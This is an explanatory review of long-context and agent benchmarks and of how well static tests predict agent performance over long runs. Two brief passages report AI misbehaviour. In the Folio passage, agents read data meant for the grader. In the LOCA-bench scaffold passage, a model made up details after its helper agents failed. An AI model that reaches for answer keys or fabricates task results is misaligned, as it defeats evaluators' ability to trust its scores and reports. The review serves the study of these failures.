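Ten models are a small sample, and some comparisons use only four or five. Five models can be ranked in 120 ways. Five of those rankings have a correlation of 0.9 or more with a given ranking, so two unrelated tests would agree that closely 4.2% of the time, according to OnlineStatBook's *Rank Randomization for Association (Spearman's ρ)*. By the usual 5% standard, a correlation across five models must therefore be at least 0.9 to be statistically significant, even in a one-sided test, which counts only positive correlations. The thresholds in University of York's *Upper Critical Values of Spearman’s Rank Correlation Coefficient Rs* are 1.0 for four models, 0.829 for six and 0.564 for ten.

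HELMET's correlation of 0.68 across ten models passes this threshold. MRCR's 0.09 doesn't, but its rough 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.7, so the true correlation could be strongly positive or strongly negative. Removing one model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, raises HELMET's correlation to 0.87 and MRCR's to 0.22.

Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TrajLong*, report correlations from even smaller samples. They gave five copies of one model, Qwen3-14B, extra training on data from agent transcripts. One copy trained on the raw transcripts. Three trained on long-context exercises made from the transcripts, in which the model had to find a passage, combine several documents, or work out the state of a file after a series of edits. The fifth trained on a mixture of the exercises. Peng and colleagues then gave all five the same final training and tested them on static tests and as agents.

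Across the five copies, MRCR had a correlation of 0.72 with BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web. It correlated negatively with SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, two coding benchmarks in which an agent has to fix real software problems. The 0.72 correlation with BrowseComp is well below the 0.9 needed for statistical significance with five models, so it is weak evidence that retrieval helps with search and not with coding, which is close to what Peng and colleagues suggest. They also compared six long-context tests with twelve agent benchmarks, which makes 72 pairs. If none were truly related, about three would still be expected to reach 0.9 by chance.

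They report a perfect correlation of 1.00 between how much the copies improved on one of RULER's needle tasks and how much they improved on a Chinese version of BrowseComp, but this is based on four training settings. Four items can be ranked in 24 orders, so two unrelated tests have a 1 in 24 chance of matching perfectly, again 4.2%. The correlation between a different RULER task and a tool-use benchmark was 0.81 across six copies, just below the threshold of 0.829.

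The training results are stronger evidence of a link than the correlations, because Peng and colleagues changed the training and measured the effect. A copy of the model without the extra training fixed 42.1% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, and the copy trained on the mixture of exercises fixed 54.4%. Its MRCR score also rose, from 16.6 to 20.2. However, the copy trained on raw transcripts fixed 53.6% of the SWE-bench Verified problems. Turning the transcripts into long-context exercises added only 0.8 points, so most of the gain probably came from the transcripts themselves.

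### General ability

HELMET might predict agent scores simply because stronger models do better at everything. Its correlation with agent scores was slightly higher when the models had only the relevant tools, which supports this explanation, since HELMET doesn't seem to measure an ability that matters more in fuller contexts.

A more direct check compares each model's average agent score before and after all the tools are added. The score fell 7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 31% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, with the other models in between. If a static test measured the ability to cope with a fuller context, models that scored higher on it should have kept a larger share of their agent score. The rank correlation between HELMET score and the share kept is 0.19. For MRCR it is −0.38, so models with better MRCR scores tended to lose more. Neither correlation is significant with ten models, but they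 give no sign that either test predicts how much a model's performance will drop.

Length alone didn't cause the drop. When Li and colleagues shortened the tool descriptions for Gemini 2.5 Flash from 42,000 to 24,000 tokens, its score on tool-use tasks barely changed (34.8% before and 35.5% after). On one set of web-browsing tasks, about half of its tool calls went to tools meant for other kinds of work, compared with only about 5% on SWE-bench. The extra tools sometimes helped. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on BrowseComp rose from 16.2% to 23.1% with them, and in the transcripts, agents used specialized tools to find information that an ordinary web search would have missed. Unlike the irrelevant essays added to a synthetic test, extra tools can be useful, so an agent has to work out which ones are distractors.

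Scores on general exams are also a poor guide to agent performance. In *APTBench*, Qin, Xi and colleagues (2025) found six models that scored between 86 and 88 on MMLU but differed by 30 points on SWE-bench Verified. They found similarly weak correlations for tests of school maths and of writing short programs. HELMET must therefore measure something more relevant to agent performance than these exams do, though this may not be specifically the ability to handle a long transcript.

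### Narrow ranges

A correlation also depends on how widely the models' scores vary. The exam correlations in Qin and colleagues' study may be weak partly because most of the models scored between 80 and 90 on MMLU and school maths, close enough for small errors to change their order. Their scores on SWE-bench Verified ranged from about 20 to over 60.

The problem is worse when all the models are copies of one model. The four copies that Peng and colleagues trained on exercises solved between 66.0% and 67.6% of SWE-bench Verified when given three attempts at each problem, a difference of eight problems out of 500. When scores are averaged over three attempts, the rank correlation between MRCR and SWE-bench Verified is −0.30 across the five copies with extra training. The copy without extra training scored lowest on both tests, and including it makes the correlation positive, at 0.26.

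HELMET had the opposite problem because its 35 models differed so much that even a crude test could rank many of them correctly. Both kinds of sample are valid, but for different questions. A correlation across very different models helps a buyer narrow a long list, but it is little help in choosing between the final two candidates.

### The scaffold

An agent score depends on both the model and the scaffold, so a static test could fail to predict agent scores because the scaffolds differ. Qin and colleagues faced this problem because they took agent scores from developers' published reports. They used results from the same scaffold "whenever possible", so some differences remain.

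Li and colleagues ran all ten models in one scaffold, so different scaffolds can't explain MRCR's low correlation. A shared scaffold may still suit some models better than others, and one change in the set-up lowered MRCR's correlation from 0.53 to 0.09 even though the models and tasks stayed the same.

In Peng and colleagues' experiment, MRCR scores seemed to correlate with performance on search tasks but not on coding tasks, and the scaffolds could explain why. The search agents summarized earlier history and cut long web pages to fit. The coding agents, tested on SWE-bench Verified, used a different scaffold with a limit of 131,072 tokens. The two groups of tasks thus differed both in subject and in what stayed in the context, and five copies of one model are too few to separate these causes.

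### Questions made from transcripts

Qin and colleagues also built a test that falls between a synthetic test and a full agent run, by cutting successful transcripts into static questions. In one type of question, the model reads the first steps of an attempt to fix a bug and chooses the best next step from several options. In another, it has to write the next command exactly. The wrong options are often plans from later in the same transcript, so they are sensible steps at the wrong time. They designed the test for base models, which have not yet learned to follow instructions and can't work as agents, so that developers could estimate a model's potential before finishing its training.

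Scores on these questions correlated much more strongly with the finished models' results on SWE-bench Verified than exam scores did. This suggests that a static test can rank agents if its content comes from agents' work. The test is still easier than real agentic work because every transcript comes from a successful attempt, so the model never has to continue from its own mistakes.

Longer contexts seem to have made the prediction worse. When Qin and colleagues removed the tasks with the longest contexts, mostly between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, the correlation with SWE-bench Verified became stronger. They suggest that some of the base models handled long inputs poorly. The base version of GLM-4.5 scored zero on the 241 questions that required writing the next command in a long bug-fixing transcript, although the finished version was among the best on SWE-bench Verified. The zero score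 reflects the base model's trouble with very long prompts more than the finished model's ability as an agent.

### What a failed simple test can show

Yen and colleagues show that the needle test predicts poorly, but they still recommend simple synthetic tasks as a "sanity check" during development. Finding a sentence in a long text is a small part of most long tasks, so a model that can't do it is unlikely to manage the rest. The test can therefore rule models out even when it can't rank those that pass, which may still fail for many other reasons.

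Qwen2-57B's needle score, for example, fell from 100% at 32,000 tokens to 36% at 128,000, a length that includes token positions beyond those in its training. At 128,000 tokens it also scored 12.7 on answering questions from retrieved passages and close to zero on ranking passages and on giving answers with citations. A developer could have ruled out using the model at that length by running only a needle test, which takes little compute.

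But Gemini 1.5 Pro had almost the same needle score, 36.2%, and the best results of the seven models on two of the three realistic tasks. It also averaged 91.0% on a set of harder retrieval tasks at the same length. Its failure must have come from something specific to the needle test, such as the wording of the prompt or how the model answered. A developer who sees such a score should read the model's outputs before rejecting the model.

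The argument is weaker for difficult synthetic tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored only 35.5 on MRCR but was the second-best agent of ten, and Qwen3-Next had the lowest MRCR score but ranked fifth as an agent. MRCR requires a model to pick out one of several similar texts by its place in the order. Few agent tasks require this, so a model can do badly on MRCR and still be a good agent.

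## What happens when an agent must work in a controlled environment that keeps growing?

Testers can control the length of the context in a padded test, but the model only has to answer a question. Most agent benchmarks involve more work, but the transcript can end up at almost any length. *LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026) is designed to combine controlled length with agentic work. It keeps each task the same and enlarges the environment around it, meaning the emails, databases and files that the agent can reach with its tools.

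### How the environment grows

LOCA-bench has 15 tasks, adapted from an older agent benchmark called Toolathlon. In one of them, the agent draws up a timetable of final exams. The details are scattered across emails and announcements on Canvas, a website universities use to run courses. The agent has to find every exam, match it to the right course and enter it in a spreadsheet sorted by starting time. It must leave out courses that have no exam or are exempt.

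Real online services require accounts and change over time, so Zeng and colleagues built local imitations of them, including email, a calendar, an online shop and several databases. These mock servers offer the same tools as the originals and return results in the same format. A program then fills the servers with data. For the exam task, the tester sets the number of courses, the share of exams announced by email and the amount of distracting material. The program builds courses, announcements and emails to fit these settings, using hand-written templates. Because the program generates all the exams, the correct timetable is also known.

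A script measures the size of an environment by calling the tools, collecting all the output an agent would need to read, and counting the tokens. Zeng and colleagues call this number the environment description length. An agent's transcript will be longer than this if the agent reads everything once, because the transcript also includes its reasoning and tool calls, and shorter if the agent gives up early.

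Each task comes in seven sizes, from 8,000 to 256,000 tokens, with five randomly generated versions of each size. That makes 75 runs per size and 525 in total. When the agent finishes, another script compares the final state of the environment, such as the contents of the spreadsheet, with the correct state. The agent gets 1 if they match and 0 otherwise, so it fails if even one exam is missing.

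### Scores fall, and the order of the models changes

The table shows the percentage of tasks each model solved at six of the seven sizes. All models used the same simple scaffold.

| Model | Context window | 8,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 | 96,000 | 128,000 | 256,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 200,000 | 96.0 | 84.0 | 65.3 | 45.3 | 34.0 | 14.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 400,000 | 72.0 | 60.0 | 52.0 | 44.0 | 38.7 | 21.3 |
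| Gemini 3 Flash | 1,050,000 | 64.0 | 40.0 | 36.0 | 32.0 | 21.3 | 17.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 130,000 | 78.7 | 61.3 | 45.3 | 16.0 | 10.7 | 6.7 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 200,000 | 69.3 | 42.7 | 28.0 | 22.7 | 20.0 | 5.3 |
| GLM-4.7 | 200,000 | 76.0 | 42.7 | 28.0 | 14.7 | 10.7 | 5.3 |
| Kimi K2 | 260,000 | 74.7 | 38.7 | 25.3 | 13.3 | 8.0 | 2.7 |

Opus 4.5 solved far more tasks than GPT-5.2 in the smallest environments but fewer at 128,000 tokens and above. GPT-5.2's later lead was small and could be due to chance, since at 256,000 tokens it solved 16 of 75 tasks and Opus solved 11. The loss of Opus's early lead of 18 tasks is harder to attribute to chance.

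Across the seven models, the rank correlation between scores at 8,000 and at 256,000 tokens is −0.16. Seven models are too few to establish much, but there is no sign that the best agents in a small environment are also the best in a large one. If results on the same tasks in a smaller environment don't predict the ranking in a larger one, a static test is unlikely to.

The two models that climbed furthest, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2, also have the largest context windows. When a transcript outgrew a model's window, the scaffold cut off the oldest text, and the agent had to fetch it again. In the 256,000-token environment, Opus's tools returned an average of 1.5 million tokens per task, about six times the environment's size. Opus's lead over GPT-5.2 disappeared at 96,000 tokens, where Opus's average transcript reached 173,000 tokens and nearly filled its window. The reversal may therefore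 be due as much to window size as to how well each model uses a long context.

Truncation doesn't explain the whole decline, though. Opus had already lost 31 points at 64,000 tokens, where its transcripts averaged 114,000 tokens, well within its window. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash lost 51 and 47 points between the smallest and largest environments, while their transcripts at the largest size averaged only 158,000 and 142,000 tokens.

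### More text or more work?

A larger environment also gives the agent more work, since an exam timetable for 160 courses is harder to make than one for ten. In a padded test, by contrast, the extra text can be discarded. *TRACER* (2026) reports that on five of the LOCA-bench tasks, agents that kept their whole context succeeded 37% of the time, while agents whose context was heavily and uniformly truncated almost always failed.

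All-or-nothing scoring magnifies the effect of extra work. If, for example, an agent handled each course correctly 99% of the time, however long its context, its chance of getting the whole timetable right would be 0.99 raised to the power of the number of courses.

| Courses | Chance of a correct timetable |
|---|---|
| 10 | 90% |
| 50 | 61% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 160 | 20% |

This imaginary agent is as careful with the last course as with the first, yet its scores fall about as steeply as those of the real models. Zeng and colleagues say that their design isolates the effect of context length, but it doesn't, because the amount of work grows too. Opus averaged 21 tool calls at 8,000 tokens and 46 at 64,000, before truncation could have forced much repetition. A tester could separate the two effects by keeping the number of courses fixed and adding only irrelevant emails. The program that generates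 the environments has settings for this, but the published experiments vary only the total size.

How much the agents read suggests that extra work isn't the only cause either. An agent that stayed equally careful would read more as the environment grew, but most of the models stopped reading more once the environment reached around 96,000 tokens. GPT-5.2's tools returned 99,000 tokens at that size and only 125,000 when the environment was more than twice as large. MiniMax-M2.1 read 81,000 tokens when the environment held 128,000, but only 53,000 when it held 256,000. Reading less isn't always a fault, since an agent can sometimes have a database do the counting, but the models that read more also tended to score higher.

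### Four ways of failing

Zeng and colleagues read the transcripts and describe four kinds of failure that were rare in small environments.

The first was weaker reasoning across sources. In the exam task, one agent used only the Canvas announcements. It ignored the exams announced by email and never looked up which course each exam belonged to, so its timetable was incomplete.

Agents also missed instructions. One had to calculate the share of visitors to each version of a website who bought something or took a similar action, and record the results in an existing file without changing the column names. It named a column "A_conversion_pct" instead of "A_conversion %". The rates shown in the example are all correct, but the run failed.

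Some agents stopped searching too soon. One agent was looking for products that met certain criteria in a shop with more than 200 products. It fetched the first 100, found none that qualified, and finished without writing anything to its results file.

Finally, agents used values that differed from the ones they had read. One agent checking factory sensors retrieved a vibration reading of 1.61 for a machine, within the normal range of 0.5 to 2.0. When it wrote the code to analyze the data, it typed 2.46 instead and then reported the machine as faulty.

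Zeng and colleagues illustrate each failure with one transcript and don't count how often each occurred, so the four can't be ranked by importance. But a static test would detect some more easily than others. A padded test could expose the altered sensor reading, because the model would only have to copy a number out of a long text. It couldn't expose the abandoned product search, because a static context already contains everything the model will see, so the model never has to decide whether to open the next page.

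### The same model in different scaffolds

Zeng and colleagues also held the environment at 128,000 tokens and changed how the scaffold managed the context. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

| Change to the scaffold | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.7 | 21.3 | 38.7 |
| Deletes old tool results | 12.0 | 24.0 | 40.0 |
| Deletes old reasoning | 12.0 | 28.0 | 37.3 |
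| Compaction | 13.3 | 24.0 | 36.0 |
| Tells the model how much room is left | 4.0 | 33.3 | 41.3 |
| Lets the model keep notes in files | 8.0 | 30.7 | 44.0 |
| Lets the model call tools from code | 24.0 | 30.7 | 49.3 |

Differences of three or four points amount to two or three tasks and mean little. Only the last row, programmatic tool calling, shows a clear gain for all three models. In this method, the model writes a short program that calls the tools and processes what they return, and only the program's final result enters the context. One such program for the online shop requested pages of products until none were left, so it didn't stop after the first 100.

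A running count of the remaining room helped Gemini but seemed to hurt DeepSeek, so whether a scaffold helps or hurts can depend on the model.

Opus 4.5's score varied more between scaffolds than the three leading models' scores differed from one another. It solved 34.0% of the tasks in the simple scaffold, 40.0% with Zeng and colleagues' version of programmatic tool calling and 49.3% with Anthropic's version. In Anthropic's agent framework, which can split work among several copies of the model, its score fell to 26.7%. A possible reason appears in the transcripts of the Canvas tasks, where Opus launched helpers to collect information about quizzes and assignments but didn't give them the tools they needed. It then had to do the work itself with much of its context already used, and eventually made up some details.

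A decline on LOCA-bench therefore belongs to a model and a scaffold together, which matters for any safety claim based on such a score.

### Newer models

The models in these experiments date from late 2025, and later ones do much better. *Context as an Environment* (Lin, Ang and colleagues, 2026) collects figures showing that MiniMax-M2.1 solved 5.3% of the tasks at 256,000 tokens and its successor, MiniMax M3, solved 49.3% with the same basic kind of scaffold. M3's million-token window probably accounts for part of the gain.

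Lin and colleagues, who work at Alibaba, also tested the company's Qwen3.8-Max in four scaffolds, including their own, Scroll. They ran each task once.

| How the scaffold handles a growing context | 128,000 | 256,000 | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarizes old history | 86.7 | 65.3 | 21.4 |
| Removes old history but lets the model search it | 88.0 | 66.7 | 21.3 |
| Lets the model call tools from code | 89.3 | 85.3 | 4.0 |
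| Scroll: code, plus a searchable log of everything | 89.3 | 86.7 | 2.6 |

At 128,000 tokens, the four scaffolds score within 2.6 points of one another. Two of them lose over 20 points when the environment doubles, but the scores at 128,000 tokens don't show which two. A static test gives Qwen3.8-Max a single score, but the model's performance declines by a different amount with each scaffold, so no test of the model alone could predict all four declines.

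These results don't settle whether the decline comes from having more text to read or more work to do, because code removes both. With code, the model no longer reads every announcement or handles every course separately. Code also doesn't prevent the decline in every model. In Scroll, DeepSeek-V4-Pro fell from 69.3% to 58.7% and Qwen3.7-Max from 78.7% to 60.0%. Kimi K2.7 stayed level, at 30.7% and 32.0%, but its scores were too low for that stability to count in its favor.

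Like code, an explicit, regularly updated record of the task's state can help agents. *Beyond Memory* (2026) reports that agents with such a record performed about equally well from 96,000 to 256,000 tokens, with three different models. At 256,000 tokens, they beat the best alternative by 11 to 16 points.

The templates may overstate how well agents that use code would do in a real inbox, because a program that can parse one templated announcement can parse hundreds. In a real inbox, a lecturer might move an exam in the fourth reply to an email about something else, and the program would miss it. An agent that reads everything itself might find a real inbox of the same length easier, because the templates produce hundreds of announcements with nearly the same wording, and such close lookalikes are especially distracting.

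Ruan, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Folio*, made the test more like a long working session. Their agents did 15 LOCA-bench tasks in a row, with the record of earlier tasks carried forward in full or condensed form. All the agents used DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and they solved between 49 and 66 of 75 tasks, depending on the scaffold. The researchers' own scaffold, which keeps short notes on old tool calls and lets the agent retrieve the originals, scored highest. In one exam task, this scaffold cleared 793 kilobytes of Canvas announcements from the context. The agent then wrote a program to extract the exam details from the stored copies and produced a correct timetable.

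These totals are less certain than they look, for two reasons. The winning scaffold's lead came mostly from two of the 15 kinds of task. On one, an analysis of ice hockey data, it solved four of five versions and every other scaffold solved none. The 75 runs are therefore closer to 15 independent observations than to 75. Also, an automatic check flagged between 8 and 27 of each scaffold's 75 runs because the agent had read data meant for the grader, and Ruan and colleagues left these runs in the totals. Agents that can explore their environment may find the answer key, a problem that a test with a fixed context doesn't have.

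### Questions about a finished transcript

Running agents is expensive, so some researchers instead ask a model questions about a finished transcript, as Qin and colleagues did with their bug-fixing transcripts.

In *AgentLongBench*, Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026) generated transcripts of a guessing game in which the player has to identify a hidden Pokémon, one of several hundred cartoon creatures with known attributes. In each round, the player searches a database and makes a guess, and the game reports which attributes of the guess were right. The player is a simple program, not a language model, with settings for how often it forgets a clue or tries something new. The transcripts run from 32,000 to 4 million tokens. A model then reads a transcript and answers questions about it, such as whether a certain name appeared in the search results of two particular rounds.

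The same game can fill a context in two ways. In the concise version, each search returns only the creatures that meet all the conditions, so reaching the desired length takes hundreds of rounds. In the verbose version, each search returns a separate full list for every condition, so it takes fewer rounds, each with far more text. Fang and colleagues also estimated how much text a model must go through to gather the evidence for one answer. The table shows GPT-4.1's results when every transcript was 128,000 tokens long.

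| Version | Question is about | Tokens to go through | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbose | the game's feedback | 536 | 68.2% |
| Concise | the game's feedback | 2,044 | 47.3% |
| Concise | search results | 3,041 | 36.0% |
| Verbose | search results | 11,440 | 25.3% |

Accuracy varied by 43 points with no change in length. It fell steadily as the amount of relevant text rose, but there are only four rows, and the questions about feedback and search results are also of different kinds. A padded test with one score for 128,000 tokens doesn't show this variation.

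Fang and colleagues also replaced all the names and attributes with codes such as "Item_84". GPT-4.1 had scored roughly 30% to 40% in shorter transcripts on questions that required identifying the hidden creature, but with the codes, almost every model scored close to zero. The models apparently relied on what they already knew about Pokémon, which would make a test with familiar content look easier than it is.

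### Do synthetic and real transcripts agree?

Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2026) used both kinds in *AMA-Bench*. They collected 208 transcripts of agents browsing websites, fixing software, querying databases, playing games, doing simulated household tasks and answering research questions. Annotators wrote 12 questions about each transcript, and GPT-5.2 answered 72% of them correctly. The transcripts average 57,500 tokens, but mainly because the research transcripts average 289,000. The averages for the other five task types range from 6,000 to 34,000, so most of the test uses transcripts that are short by current standards.

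The synthetic transcripts come from two simple game worlds and range from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. One program plays the games nearly perfectly, with some random mistakes added, and another writes the questions and answers.

Zhao and colleagues compared 15 memory systems, which are programs that store a transcript and pass selected parts of it to the model, using two models from the same family. They report a strong rank correlation between the systems' scores on the two kinds of transcript and conclude that the synthetic ones are a faithful substitute. Because they ranked memory systems rather than models, the comparison shows at most that synthetic transcripts can help a developer choose a memory system.

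Even that is less certain than the conclusion suggests. For six methods run with Qwen3-32B, the published scores on one synthetic game and on the real database transcripts have a rank correlation of 0.66. Another comparison uses real transcripts with Qwen3-32B and synthetic transcripts with GPT-5-mini. Zhao and colleagues say the order of the six systems stays the same, but the rank correlation is only 0.14. HippoRAG2, for example, ranks second on the real transcripts and fifth on the synthetic ones. Both the model and the transcripts changed, so either could explain the difference in rankings. Neither correlation is statistically significant.

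Zhao and colleagues also tested Mem0, a memory system that extracts facts from text, on ordinary prose and an agent's transcript. It extracted four facts from a short passage in which a man called John says that he likes pizza, works as a software engineer and has a dog named Max, but none from 15 steps of the transcript.

### Answering and acting

Zhao and colleagues tested whether a model that answers questions well about a transcript also acts well. They gave one agent, based on Qwen3-32B, six ways of remembering its history and compared how many questions it answered correctly with how many tasks it completed using each. The Pearson correlation between the two was 0.96 in a text adventure game and 0.98 in a set of real database tasks. This is good evidence that questions can identify the better memory system for a given agent. Questions also take much less time. With the full history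 in its context, the agent needed 1.4 seconds per question and 36 minutes per task in the text adventure.

The ranking of the memory systems carried over from questions to tasks better than the size of the differences between them. On the database tasks, the best memory system answered more than four times as many questions correctly as the worst (57.4% against 12.9%), but the agent completed only 1.7 times as many tasks with it as with the worst (26.2% against 15.6%). All six results come from one model, so they don't show that the model that answers best also acts best.

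Questions about a transcript also share the limits of the needle test, because the model is told what to look for and its answers don't affect what happens next. In AMA-Bench, each question starts from the same stored history, in which someone or something else has already decided what to search for and when to stop. A model might correctly answer that the agent in the online shop had checked 100 of more than 200 products, but still fail to open the next page when working in the shop itself.

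## What changes when the agent's own earlier output fills the context?

An agent's context fills up with its own commands, notes and conclusions, including the wrong ones. If reading them makes further mistakes more likely, performance will fall over a long run in a way that a synthetic test padded with other people's essays can't reproduce. But long runs would fail more often than short ones even if earlier mistakes had no effect on later ones, because more steps can go wrong.

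### Small risks add up

If each of *n* steps succeeds with probability *p*, regardless of what happened before, the whole run succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this formula to calculate that the success rate drops to a chosen level *s* after ln(*s*)/ln(*p*) steps.

| Accuracy per step | Success over 100 steps | Steps until success drops to 50% |
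|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.6% | 14 |
| 99% | 37% | 69 |
| 99.5% | 61% | 139 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 |

Padded tests rarely measure accuracy this finely. A model with 99% accuracy has a 37% chance of a perfect score on 100 questions, so a developer could easily mistake it for one with 99.9% accuracy. Over a 100-step run, the more accurate model would succeed more than twice as often.

The formula holds only if the steps are independent, accuracy stays constant and the agent never repairs a mistake, but agents do repair mistakes. *When to Intervene* (2026) reports that agents that had recovered from one error recovered from 56.8% of later ones, and from 76.0% when the later error was the same type as the first. If an agent with 99% accuracy per step repaired 56.8% of its errors, it would succeed in 65% of 100-step runs instead of 37%. The recovery rate for all errors may be lower, since these agents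 had already recovered once.

The success rate of whole runs doesn't show whether the error rate rises during a run. Suppose half of an agent's tasks are easy, with 99.9% accuracy per step, and half are hard, with 97%. Using the average accuracy of 98.45%, the formula predicts 21% success over 100 steps. The true figure would be 48%, because most of the easy tasks succeed. A mixture like this could hide a rising error rate.

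Scoring each step separately is more informative, with a step counted as correct if it follows properly from the step before, even if the earlier step was wrong. If the share of correct steps is the same at step 100 as at step 1, long runs fail only because small risks add up. If the share falls, the cause could be the length of the context or the mistakes in it. To tell which, a tester has to vary the mistakes while keeping the length the same.

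### Models that read their own mistakes

Sinha and colleagues tested models on a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt listed 100 common five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. On every turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total, without writing out any reasoning. Five of the seven open models got nearly every first turn right. But even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, that would have taken 69 turns. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on.

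The models had trouble keeping a running total. They remained nearly perfect when they only had to look up each word's number, which is close to a needle test, and did equally well when they only had to add two numbers.

The researchers then replaced the models' earlier answers with prepared ones in the same format and varied how many were wrong. If all the earlier answers were correct, any drop in accuracy between turn 1 and turn 100 must come from length, and any further drop when some were wrong must come from the mistakes.

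Smaller models lost accuracy by turn 100 even when the history contained only correct answers. Three very large models (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) stayed nearly perfect with such a history, but became less accurate as the share of wrong answers in it rose. Larger models were no less prone to this effect, which Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. They suggest that it arises because models are trained to predict the likeliest continuation of a text, and another mistake is a likely continuation of a series of mistakes.

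The correct history works like padding because it lengthens the context without adding anything misleading. A test using only this history would have shown almost no problems in the three largest models.

The scoring would wrongly penalize a model that noticed an old mistake and returned to the true total, because its answer wouldn't follow from the previous one. This probably didn't happen often, because without reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 couldn't reliably add more than six of the numbers in one turn, let alone a hundred.

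By contrast, Qwen3 models trained to reason before answering were about as accurate at turn 100 with a history of wrong answers as with a history of correct ones. Sinha and colleagues suggest that the training may have taught the models to aim for the right answer rather than a plausible continuation, or that the models may have started each turn afresh because the software deleted their reasoning from earlier turns. Ordinary Gemma models still self-conditioned when they reasoned step by step, but they had neither the training nor the deletion, so their result doesn't show which one matters. This matters for agents because some scaffolds keep old reasoning and others delete it.

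Keeping only the most recent turns in context also helped Gemma3-12B last longer, but this works only because the task requires nothing older than the last total. An agent that lost the user's first instructions this way would soon make mistakes.

Sinha and colleagues looked for the same pattern in a published collection of failed agent runs. They judged that the failures resembled self-conditioning in about 20% of cases on GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, 33% on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and 48% on ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks. These loose estimates include agents that misjudged their progress because of earlier output, and nobody reran the agents with corrected histories to see whether they would have succeeded.

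Models also tend to repeat mistakes they have read. *Pigeonholing* (2026) tested seven open models on hard multiple-choice science questions, with wrong answers from the user or the model already in the context. Over 75% of the models' wrong choices repeated one of those answers. With three wrong options, a random wrong choice would match a single earlier mistake a third of the time. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) describes small models that repeat a tool call they have just seen fail. It relates this to an older finding that the more often a sentence appears in the context, the more likely a model is to write it again.

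### When a mistake changes what the model reads next

In the running-total task, a wrong answer doesn't change which word comes next, but an agent's mistake often changes what it reads next because the agent decides what to search for. *Haystack Engineering* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2025) introduces HaystackCraft, a test built to include this effect.

HaystackCraft uses all of English Wikipedia, nearly 7 million articles, and 500 questions, most of which require information from two to four articles. For each question, it puts the necessary articles into the context and fills the remaining space with the articles that a search program, or retriever, ranked highest. One retriever, BM25, matches the question's words, another compares meanings, and a third combines the two rankings. HaystackCraft can also rerank the results using the links between articles, which favors articles well connected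 to the top results.

In the static version, twelve models answered each question after reading one such context. The F1 score measures how much an answer's words overlap with those of the correct answer. All twelve models scored lower with 128,000 tokens than without distractors. With BM25, o4-mini fell from 76.0 to 67.6 out of 100, and Llama-3.1-70B fell from 67.7 to 30.7.

In longer contexts, the retriever that compares meanings produced harder distractors than BM25 for 11 of the 12 models. Reranking by links made the contexts easier, raising Llama-3.1-70B's score with the combined retriever from 25.1 to 36.2. The order of the articles also affected some models' scores. At 128,000 tokens, Gemma-3-27B scored 51.7 with BM25's articles in ranked order and 38.9 with the same articles in random order.

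The dynamic version tested eight models on 100 of the questions. In every round except the last, the model read the articles, summarized what it had found and rewrote the question. The retriever then used the rewritten question to fill the next context, and the model read the new articles together with its own earlier summaries. In the last round, it gave its answer. The researchers fixed the number of rounds at one, two or three. In a separate condition, the model could answer when it was ready, within three rounds.

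The table gives F1 scores with BM25 and reranking by links. "None" means the context had no distractors, and "128k" means distractors filled it to 128,000 tokens.

| Model | One round, none | One round, 128k | Three rounds, none | Three rounds, 128k | Free to stop, none | Free to stop, 128k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 78.3 | 75.2 | 71.7 | 63.3 | 76.5 | 72.0 |
| GPT-5 mini | 79.9 | 72.5 | 40.8 | 40.7 | 73.5 | 65.5 |
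| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.9 | 69.7 | 69.1 | 54.8 | 68.4 | 62.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 74.6 | 65.4 | 71.5 | 57.0 | 71.6 | 65.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 72.0 | 68.7 | 49.9 | 46.2 | 69.1 | 59.8 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 66.5 | 45.5 | 39.1 | 29.3 | 64.9 | 40.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.6 | 48.1 | 24.0 | 21.9 | 43.6 | 35.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56.9 | 40.0 | 26.5 | 32.8 | 34.5 | 29.7 |

In one round, GPT-5 mini did about as well as GPT-5. With three enforced rounds, GPT-5 mini's score fell by half, even without distractors, while GPT-5 lost only 7 points. Filling the context with distractors lowered GPT-5 mini's score by 7 points, and adding two rounds lowered it by 39. The other retriever in the dynamic test, which matches text by meaning, gave nearly the same results for GPT-5 mini.

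A constant risk of error in each round doesn't explain these figures well. If every round carried the same risk as the single-round test and no mistake could be repaired, GPT-5 mini would score about 51 after three rounds and GPT-5 about 48. GPT-5 mini scored lower, and GPT-5 scored much higher. The comparison is rough, because F1 isn't a success rate and a question that is hard in the first round is probably still hard in the third. Three rounds are also too few to show whether the risk rises with each round.

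Small differences in the table may be due to chance. Without distractors, the choice of retriever should hardly affect scores, yet Llama-3.1-8B's three-round score was 26.5 with one retriever and 36.7 with the other.

### Are enforced rounds a fair test?

A real agent can stop once it has found the answer, but HaystackCraft makes the model rewrite a question it may already be able to answer. In the last round, the prompt contains only the model's latest version of the question, not the original. Asked for a band member's country of citizenship, GPT-5 mini identified the musician, rewrote the question to ask whether he was a citizen of the United States, and gave "Yes" as its final answer. It turned another question into a multiple-choice question and answered "A." GPT-5, asked for the year in which the Brazilian republic was formed, added a request for the exact date and answered "15 November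 1889" instead of "1889."

These answers lost points mainly because the question had changed. Most scaffolds keep the user's request in the context, so an agent would be less likely to fail this way. It could still happen after compaction if the summary misstated the request.

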